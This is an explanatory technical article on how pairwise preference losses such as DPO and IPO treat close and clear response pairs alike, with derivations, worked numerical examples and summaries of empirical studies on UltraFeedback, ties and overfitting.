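# How pairwise preference losses neglect the quality gap between responses, and what that does to language model fine-tuning

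## What does a pairwise preference loss teach a language model?

A pairwise preference loss trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better response in each pair. Minimizing the loss makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use such losses late in training, mostly to shape qualities like helpfulness and tone, which are hard to write down as rules. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

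A preference label records which of two responses won, but not by how much. A close pair, in which one response is barely better, gets the same label as a clear pair, in which a correct response is set against a dangerous one. The quality gap, written Δ, is how much better the preferred response is than the dispreferred one, on whatever scale a person or a scoring model supplies. (Many papers call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected".) In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he still updates, Lambert (2025) describes DPO as giving every pair equal weight and lists several variants that try to change this. His description needs some qualifying, for reasons that depend on where the pairs come from and how the loss is derived.

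### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on preferences raises and lowers these probabilities.

After pretraining on web text, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on good responses, written by people or by stronger models. The training raises the probability of each token in those responses, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022)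 applied SFT with about 13,000 prompts to make InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT later followed.

SFT works only with examples to imitate, so it can't make use of a bad response. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one. Preference training therefore uses pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. The judgment is purely relative. Lambert notes that both responses may be correct, or both wrong, and the model can still learn from the comparison.

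### Where the labels come from

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs. The labels were noisy, with any two labelers agreeing only 72.6% of the time. Some projects also had labelers mark how strongly they preferred the winner on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary label for training.

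Most open datasets now get their labels from a judge model, a language model that developers prompt to rate or compare responses. The standard example, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), collected 63,967 instructions and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small open models. GPT-4 then gave every response separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses in one prompt, to keep the scores comparable, and had to explain each score.

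UltraFeedback originally contained a good deal of information about quality gaps, but most of it was lost when *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) converted the dataset into pairs for DPO. For each prompt, the response with the highest mean score became the preferred one, and one of the other three was picked at random as dispreferred. The random choice was meant to keep the data diverse and make the training task harder than always using the worst response would. The resulting "binarized" version, a set of triples without scores, became a standard training set, with 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

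Random selection produces pairs with quality gaps of every size, some of them very small. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of five widely used DPO datasets, criticizes UltraFeedback's scores as inconsistent and observes that the two responses in a pair sometimes have the same score. Other developers choose large gaps on purpose. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent family of Japanese models, describes pairing the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. The models' developers also removed pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to match a length.

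Labels can also come from a reward model, a network, usually a modified language model, that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts common preference datasets by where their responses and labels come from, lists reward models and judge models as the usual labelers for pairs whose two responses come from different models. Some recipes label pairs without scoring them. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model is better on average, but this rule doesn't measure the gap in any particular pair.

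### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn wins and losses into something a model can learn from, one needs an assumption about how quality produces them. Nearly all of this field uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is also, up to a change of scale, the formula behind chess ratings. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference:

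$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A has reward 2.0 and B has reward 1.5. The gap is Δ = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so A should win about 62 comparisons in 100. If B's reward were −1.0, the gap would be 3 and A should win about 95. If the rewards were equal, A should win about 50. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't change the expected win rate.

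Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference is a log odds, so a gap of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1 and a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback are not in these units. Half a point on their five-point scale could correspond to almost any win rate, so anyone who uses the scores in a Bradley–Terry formula has to choose how to convert them.

### Route one: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

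Ouyang and colleagues went from pairs to a tuned model in two stages. They first trained a reward model with six billion parameters on the labelers' comparisons. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, its loss was

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the label the human chose. Minimizing it over the dataset is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation.

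In the second stage the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This is online training, because the responses come from the model as it trains. Left alone, the process tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and a language model under enough pressure will drift toward odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the full objective is to maximize

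$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the log of each response's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference model. If the two models assign the same probabilities, the KL is zero. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 90–10, the KL is about 0.37. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one lets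 it move further to increase the reward.

### Route two: direct preference optimization

The first method uses a second network and a sampling loop, and is known to be difficult to get right. Rafailov and colleagues found that, in theory, neither is necessary. Their derivation starts from the same objective and takes four short steps.

First, the objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best possible model is

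$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy π* gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

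This solution looks useless in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^940 responses of just 200 tokens. But the formula also works backwards. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for a response's probability under the best model divided by its probability under the reference model. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives the second step:

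$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which we can calculate from how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The second term is still impossible to compute.

The third step removes the β log Z(x) term. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that are easy to compute from the two models.

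For the last step, Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown optimum π* with the model in training, π_θ, and fitted it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. Let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the same ratio with the model in training on top: a response's probability under π_θ divided by its probability under the reference model. Writing z for the implicit reward gap,

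$$z = \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)$$

the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(z). It is the reward model's loss again, with the language model's own log probabilities standing in for the scores. Hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

The log probabilities in this example are made up, but β = 0.1 is the value that Tunstall and colleagues used. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every pair has z = 0 and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that some steps later, the log probability of a preferred response has risen from −120 to −118, and that of the dispreferred response has dropped from −130 to −135. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so z = 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards give the preferred response about a 67% chance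 of winning a comparison.

β has a slightly different feel here than in reinforcement learning, since there is no separate penalty to switch on. It fixes the exchange rate between probability and reward. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 0.5 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's by e^5, or about 150. For a gap of 3 the factor is e^30, about ten trillion. Those sound like absurd numbers, but they accumulate over hundreds of tokens, and a small shift at each is enough.

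For each triple, Tunstall and colleagues computed the probabilities of both responses under the frozen SFT model and under the model in training, evaluated the loss, and updated the weights. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The SFT stage was essential, because the model performed terribly when they applied DPO straight to the pretrained model. This training is offline, meaning it uses a fixed set of responses, which in this case mostly came from other models. Researchers give offline training as one reason DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. Lambert, who reports those comparisons, still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style training on synthetic preferences, because it is simple and the results are strong.

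### Two pairs, one kind of record

The derivation uses the label and nothing else about the pair's quality. Here are two invented pairs as they would stand in a DPO dataset:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Why does ice float? | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. | Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands when it freezes. |
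| Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath? | No. The mixture gives off toxic gas. Use one product and rinse it away. | Yes, the two together clean better than either one alone. |

Suppose the true reward gap is 0.5 in the first pair and 3 in the second. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 62% of labelers would choose the preferred explanation of ice and 95% would choose the warning about bleach. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't record these percentages. Both rows have the same three fields and the same loss at the first step of training.

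## Does the loss really ignore how much better one response is?

Papers that modify DPO often begin by objecting that its loss ignores how much better one response is than the other. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, object that DPO uses only the order of the two responses, although annotators feel much more strongly about some pairs than others, for instance when one response is toxic. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make the same objection in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. The objection is correct for a single labeled pair but only partly correct for a whole dataset, because labels can disagree, and how often they disagree provides some information about the gap.

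### The gradient weight

The slope of the DPO loss, −log σ(z), with respect to the implicit reward gap z is −(1 − σ(z)), which is the same as −σ(−z). The reference model is frozen, so changing the parameters θ changes z only through the trained model's log probabilities. Write $\ell_w$ for its log probability of the preferred response and $\ell_l$ for that of the dispreferred one. The chain rule then gives

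$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(z)\big] = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_w-\nabla_\theta\,\ell_l\big]$$

Each training step moves the model against this gradient. The bracketed term is the direction that makes the preferred response more probable and the dispreferred one less probable. The factor βσ(−z) scales the step, and the quality gap Δ appears in neither term.

Every pair starts at z = 0, where σ(−z) is one half, so its initial weight is β/2. With β = 0.1, that is 0.05 for both the pair of explanations of why ice floats and the pair of answers about bleach. The weights then diverge during training. A pair that has reached z = 3 has a weight of about 0.005, while a pair that the model has the wrong way round, at z = −1, has a weight of 0.073. Lambert's description of DPO as giving every pair equal weight is therefore exact only at the first step. The changing weight is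 also useful, because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed it.

But z measures what the model has learned about a pair, not how far apart the responses are in quality. Suppose the preferred response in a close pair is a numbered list, and the model quickly learns to favor numbered lists. Then z rises quickly and the pair's weight falls. A clear pair, in which the dispreferred response is ruined by one wrong digit, may stay near z = 0, at almost full weight, for much longer. If the first pair had the large quality gap and the second the small one, but the texts were just as easy to tell apart as before, the weights would have changed in the same way.

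Pairs with equal weights can still have different effects, because the bracket depends on the two texts. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to write code. They kept the prompts and preferred responses fixed and changed only the source of the dispreferred responses, which were all programs that failed at least one test. As the share of these written by a model with one billion parameters, rather than one the same size as the trained model, rose from zero to 100%, the trained model's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. Every pair contained a working program and a broken one and began with the same weight, so the difference came from what the broken programs contained. The bracket's dependence on the texts is still no substitute for knowing Δ, because two safety instructions that differ by a single "not" are almost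 identical as text but very far apart in quality.

### What repeated labels would carry

The best defense of DPO looks at the labels as a group. Suppose many annotators judge each pair, every judgment goes into the dataset as its own row, and the annotators behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For this calculation, let z always mean the implicit reward of the truly better response minus that of the worse one, whichever way a particular label falls. If a share η of the annotators pick the better response, the average loss for the pair is

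$$L(z) = -\eta\log\sigma(z) - (1-\eta)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The slope of this function is σ(z) − η. The loss falls while σ(z) is below η and rises once σ(z) is above it, so it is lowest where σ(z) = η, at z = log(η/(1 − η)). *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses the same formula for what DPO should learn from clean data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, η is σ(Δ), so the minimum is at z = Δ.

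In the close pair (Δ = 0.5), about 62 annotators in 100 choose the better response, and log(62/38) is 0.49. In the clear pair (Δ = 3), about 95 do, and log(95/5) is 2.94. Without rounding, the two logs would be 0.5 and 3, matching Δ. If training overshot and pushed the close pair to z = 3, its average loss would be about 1.2, well above the 0.69 at which an untrained model starts.

The gap even affects the first step. All the rows have the same weight, but in the close pair the 38 minority rows cancel 38 of the majority rows, leaving a net push from 24 rows, compared with 90 in the clear pair. Other things being equal, the clear pair therefore pushes the model almost four times as hard, even though Δ is never an input to the loss.

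These results depend on what the frequencies measure. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that produces the Bradley–Terry formula. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the larger total, and the differences in bias follow a standard logistic distribution. If they followed a standard normal distribution instead, gaps of 0.5 and 3 would produce win rates of 69% and 99.9%, and DPO would settle at z of about 0.8 and 6.6. It would still rank the pairs correctly by gap, but it would overstate the gaps. Careless labeling makes DPO understate them. If a random 10% of labels were flipped, the formula from Qu and colleagues would give a z of 0.4 for the close pair and 1.8 for the clear pair.

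Khorasani and colleagues also point out that multiplying the rewards and the annotators' noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so however many binary labels are collected, they identify the gap only relative to the noise. For example, people might prefer the warning about bleach 95 times in 100, and prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one just as often. Both pairs would then have Δ ≈ 3, though hardly anyone would call the two mistakes equally bad. I think the complaint about toxic responses is partly about how bad the mistake is, and collecting repeated labels doesn't address that.

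### One label, or a judge that never wavers

Preference datasets rarely contain the repeated labels that the defense needs. Sun and colleagues compare them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. Its data covered 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

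With a single label, the average loss above has only one of its two terms. If the label favors the better response, that term is −log σ(z). Its slope, σ(z) − 1, is negative everywhere, so the loss keeps falling as z grows and its minimum is at z = ∞. This is true for both the close pair and the clear pair. In 38% of close pairs, the single label will favor the worse response, and the minimum will be at z = −∞.

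*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) interprets the DPO loss by comparing the model with a coin toss. Subtracting the loss from log 2 gives the log of the ratio between the probability the model assigns to the observed label and the probability of 1/2 a coin toss would assign. For one pair, this ratio starts at 1 and approaches 2 as z goes to infinity. The limit is the same whether the preferred response is slightly better or much better.

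Collecting a few labels for each pair helps only partly. With three labels, the measured share can only be none, a third, two thirds or all. All three labels agree about 86% of the time in the clear pair and, one way or the other, about 30% of the time even in the close pair. Each unanimous result puts the loss's minimum back at infinity. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows the effect in a toy problem with three actions and very uneven data. The standard loss overfits the rarely compared pairs, and the final policy settles on a wrong action with zero reward.

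Some projects collect several labels per pair and then discard the information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two such datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after setting aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Standard practice is to keep only the majority vote, which records a 62 to 38 split the same way as a unanimous choice.

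The problem is harder to fix when a judge model always picks the response it scores higher. Scores of 4.5 and 4.0 then produce the same label as scores of 4.5 and 1.5, however many times the judge labels each pair. The share η is 1 for both pairs, so the minimum stays at infinity even with more labels. The binarized UltraFeedback pairs, which take their labels from GPT-4's mean scores, are close to this case.

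Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved the single-label result for a simple setting in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has one free parameter for each response. For any positive β, every solution that minimizes the DPO loss has an infinite implicit reward gap. Changing β can affect how quickly the gap grows during training, but the gap still tends to infinity. They argue that the setting is less artificial than it looks, since a language model can have billions of parameters and the data usually have one label per pair, or at most a few.

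Real training runs stop while z is still finite. As z grows, the weight shrinks and z grows much more slowly. If the model trained on one pair alone and the size of that pair's bracket stayed fixed, z would take about 19 times as long to reach 3 as to reach 0.5. The final value of z depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and how easily the model can tell the texts apart. For a single labeled pair, none of these has to be related to Δ.

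### Why the KL penalty loses its force

DPO is supposed to inherit a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that this penalty has no effect when the gap Δ between two responses is infinite. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two responses' probabilities by exp(Δ/β). With a gap of 3, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces this factor from e^30 to e^15, so the penalty has a real effect. An infinite gap stays infinite when divided by β, so the dispreferred response gets probability zero whatever β is. The penalty weakens steadily as preferences become more one-sided.

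Small samples worsen this by making preferences look more one-sided than they are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people truly prefer 80% of the time. With three labels, it would win all three about half the time, and when it does, the model that best fits those labels would never produce the other response.

They trace the problem to log odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both DPO and reinforcement learning from a fitted reward model maximize the average log odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Improving a win rate from 50% to 60% raises the log odds by 0.41, while improving one from 99% to 99.9% raises them by 2.3, and log odds have no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself, which can't go above 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) formulates IPO's reward for a response as its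 chance of beating another response drawn from the reference model.

IPO also has a form that needs no reinforcement learning. Let h be the implicit reward gap before multiplication by β, so that z = βh, and let τ be IPO's name for the strength of the penalty. The loss for a pair is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

This is a squared error with the same target for every pair. If τ equals β, the target is z = 0.5. The loss is the same whether z is above or below the target by a given amount, so minimizing it doesn't keep pushing z higher.

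The simplest test has two responses, one of which always wins, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 50%. The best IPO model gives the winner a probability of 99.3% when τ is 0.1, 62% when τ is 1 and 51% when τ is 10. DPO gives it 100% in every case. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran a simulation with three responses, in which they compared each pair once and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO ended up always choosing the overall winner at every setting they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large. Neither test used prompts or language models, which the team left to later work.

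IPO gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, but it still doesn't use the quality gap. The target is the same for the ice pair and the bleach pair, and it fits the close pair only because I chose Δ = 0.5 for that pair.

Repeated labels make the loss reflect the quality gap. Averaged over many labels, the squared loss is lowest at z = η − 0.5, so pairs with larger gaps still get larger values of z, but on a compressed scale.

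| Labels for each pair | Loss | Best z, close pair (Δ = 0.5) | Best z, clear pair (Δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, following Bradley–Terry | DPO | 0.5 | 3 |
| Many, following Bradley–Terry | IPO, τ = β | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| One, favoring the better response | DPO | ∞ | ∞ |
| One, favoring the better response | IPO, τ = β | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) works out another consequence of the constant target. IPO's target is a shift relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the dispreferred response a log probability 10 higher than the preferred one. With τ = 0.1, the target is a shift of 5, so a model that meets it exactly still gives the worse response about 150 times the probability of the better one. Later methods use measured scores to set a different margin or target for each pair.

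### How similar pairs stand in for repeated labels

The loss is lowest at infinite z if training can set z for each pair independently. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so learning from one pair changes z for others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 science questions, each with a pair like the one about ice, in which one response gives the cause first and the other the result. One annotator labels each pair, and the cause-first response wins 620 times. If the model can detect only the order of the explanation, it has to use the same z for all 1,000 pairs. The average loss is then the same as for one pair with 1,000 labels, and it is lowest at about z = 0.5.

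Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward models. They assume that a response's reward is a smooth function of its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A suitably restricted neural network that comes close enough to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss will then predict the true preference probabilities more and more accurately as the data grow, even if each response appears in only one comparison. A network with enough freedom to memorize each pair separately still faces the situation that Fisch and colleagues describe. A large language model can both learn shared patterns and memorize particular examples, so how much of the gap DPO neglects can vary.

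Similar pairs can help even when the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, provided that its verdicts vary between prompts. If the judge favors the cause-first explanation for 62% of the questions, the labels disagree across the dataset, even though repeating any comparison would give the same label. If it instead always adds a tiny bonus for giving the cause first, all 1,000 labels agree, and the loss pushes z toward infinity even though the difference is tiny.

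There is some early evidence that this kind of generalization works. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)

 examined whether the gap between two reward-model scores predicts how often people choose the higher-scoring response. That paper found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and that models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident. The result applies to text like the training data, and to separate reward models rather than to DPO.

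Zhang and colleagues found much less success on pairs where annotators disagreed. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the win probability each model assigned to the higher-scoring response. These probabilities were about as high on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. Skywork's public reward model, which is much larger at 27 billion parameters, assigned the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs with a clear consensus and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

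For DPO itself, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares the implicit reward gaps of trained models with the differences between UltraFeedback's scores. The correlation was about 0.29 for a variant trained without the score differences, so the win–loss labels provided some information about the gap, but not much. Training with the score differences raised the correlation only to 0.34, so their absence can't fully explain why the correlation was weak.

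## What goes wrong when close pairs are fitted as hard as clear ones?

When each pair has one label and the model can fit the pairs separately, DPO pushes the implicit reward gap z toward infinity for close and clear pairs alike. Critics say this makes the model stop giving good responses that narrowly lost, learn to give poor ones that happened to win, and memorize labels that were little better than random.

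The damage depends partly on how common close pairs are, and in UltraFeedback they are common. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses equally in about 17% of pairs, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset, and 30,653 with a gap below 1.5, about half. Nath and colleagues trained on a cleaned release of the dataset, which may explain why their share of ties is higher. Some developers avoid close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses and the Qwen2 team paired the best of several samples with the worst.

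### Losing good responses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, illustrate the loss of good responses with a dataset that contains a single pair:

| Response | Score out of 10 | Label | Probability under the best DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | beats B | 1 |
| B | 8 | loses to A | 0 |

B is almost as good as A, but the model that minimizes the loss never produces B. The result would be the same if B had scored 2.

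The example assumes that training reaches the minimum. Real training stops earlier, but B's probability may still end up very low. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 50% and β is 0.1. B's probability is then 0.7% when z reaches 0.5, and about one in ten trillion when z reaches 3.

A small β can also remove a good response from the model's output, even when the loss takes the gap into account perfectly. If the true gap were 0.5 in Bradley–Terry units, z = 0.5 would be exactly right, but B would still have a probability of only 0.7%. With β = 1, the same z would leave B at 38%.

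The example also leaves out every response except A and B. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero is enough to minimize the loss, whatever happens to the preferred one. In a real language model, the probability that B loses could go to some third response instead of A. (A's own probability can even fall.)

B also appears in no other pair. In a real dataset, a response that scores 8 may lose to a 9, but similar responses will beat many 5s. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the best DPO model for such data, assuming that the preferred and dispreferred responses to a prompt are independent draws. Let w be how often a response occurs among the preferred ones and l how often it occurs among the dispreferred ones. The model multiplies the response's reference probability by (w/l)^(1/β), then rescales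 so that the probabilities add up to one. A response that loses narrowly to the very best answers but beats everything else has w greater than l, so its factor is greater than one. In Zhang and colleagues' example, B is never preferred, so its w is zero and its factor is too.

To look for the problem in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback and measured the log probability of dispreferred test responses that had scored at least 5. It fell substantially after DPO. This is weak evidence of harm, because DPO is supposed to make dispreferred responses less probable, and a response that scored 5 may have lost to one that scored 9. The measurement also leaves out low-scoring dispreferred responses, so it can't show whether DPO affected them any differently. And a model that is less likely to produce a particular response may still write others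 that are just as good.

### Reinforcing poor responses

Zhang and colleagues' second example has three responses to one prompt and two labeled pairs:

| Response | Score out of 10 | Label | Probability under the best DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | beats C | 1 − a |
| B | 1 | beats C | a |
| C | 0 | loses to A and B | 0 |

Here a can be any number from 0 to 1. Removing C minimizes the loss for both pairs, and the loss does not determine how the model divides the remaining probability between an excellent response and a terrible one.

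In practice, the reference model strongly influences how C's lost probability is divided between A and B. Suppose it gives A a probability of 10%, B 60% and C 30%, and training can adjust each response separately. Both pairs start with the same weight, so training favors A and B equally over C, and B stays six times as probable as A. As C disappears, the terrible response, B, gains 26 percentage points to reach 86%, while the excellent one, A, gains only four to reach 14%.

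One label comparing A with B would favor A. Repeated labels comparing each of them with C could also separate them. If the scores were in Bradley–Terry units, B would beat C only 73% of the time, while A would beat C almost always. The binarized version of UltraFeedback contains neither the direct comparison nor the repeated labels.

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of poor winners on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and always used the worst as the dispreferred response. Then they varied the preferred one. On UltraFeedback prompts, moving from the second-worst response to the best raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. (On this benchmark, a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figures here include a correction for length.)

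Poor winners could also make the model worse than before DPO. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, training with the second-worst responses as winners lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%. Training with the best responses as winners lowered it only to 72.3%. But better winners also widened the quality gap, so these results alone can't separate the effect of winner quality from the effect of the gap.

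### Memorizing near-ties

With a reward gap of 0.5, a single label favors the worse response so often that following the label rather than picking at random would improve the reward by only 0.06 on average. With a gap of 3, the average improvement would be about 1.36. A model therefore has little to gain from fitting close pairs, and doing so may teach it accidental features of the texts.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when near-ties enter the training data. They sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence from a language model and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labeled as preferred. When tied pairs made up half of the data, DPO produced worse translations at almost every KL divergence from the reference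 model. Performance also fell in French–English translation and in summarization. Two modified losses that allow a tie as an outcome avoided the decline on the same data.

However, the model doesn't seem to have memorized the ties. In the Chinese–English run they examined in detail, z stayed close to zero on tied pairs throughout training, and it grew much less on clear pairs than it had without the ties. A likely reason is that the winners of tied pairs have little in common, so their labels largely cancel out, as conflicting labels on a single pair would. The ties kept the model closer to the reference model but also prevented some useful learning. Part of the decline may also be simply because the winner of a tied pair could be mediocre, whereas the winner of a clear pair was the best of 32 translations.

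Removing the ties also had a drawback. On held-out tied pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs usually gave one translation a win probability near 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, the standard deviation of z on these pairs was 13.2, compared with 4.8 for the model trained on both kinds.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose scores were exactly equal. Their method uses z during training to decide whether to follow a label, reverse it or pull z back toward zero. It beat DPO by 8.3 points with no added ties and by 18.5 points with 30% ties. Each comparison was with a DPO model trained on the same data, so the growing lead doesn't show how much DPO itself declined.

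On ordinary UltraFeedback data, reversed labels seem to have mattered more than ties. Across four tests of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 57.6% when it couldn't treat pairs as ties and 51.6% when it couldn't reverse labels.

### Overfitting in long runs

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that the model tended to overfit when trained long enough with DPO, and that gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another. For example, scores rose on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations, but fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. NVIDIA thought the model overfitted and unlearned good dispreferred responses because DPO ignores the quality gap, so it added a later training stage with a loss function based on the measured gap.

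This is a developer's account of its own training, not a controlled test, and it doesn't isolate close pairs as the cause. The scores for the DPO stage that NVIDIA adopted show little sign of the trade-off. MT-Bench fell slightly, from 7.99 to 7.90, and MMLU rose from 78.3 to 78.4. But NVIDIA had already taken precautions by training for only one pass through the data, selecting examples with high-quality preferred responses, and adding a supervised loss on those responses.

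A low β may also have contributed. NVIDIA searched between 0.0003 and 0.003 for this stage, far below the 0.1 that Tunstall and colleagues used, so even a modest z required an enormous change in the two responses' relative probabilities.

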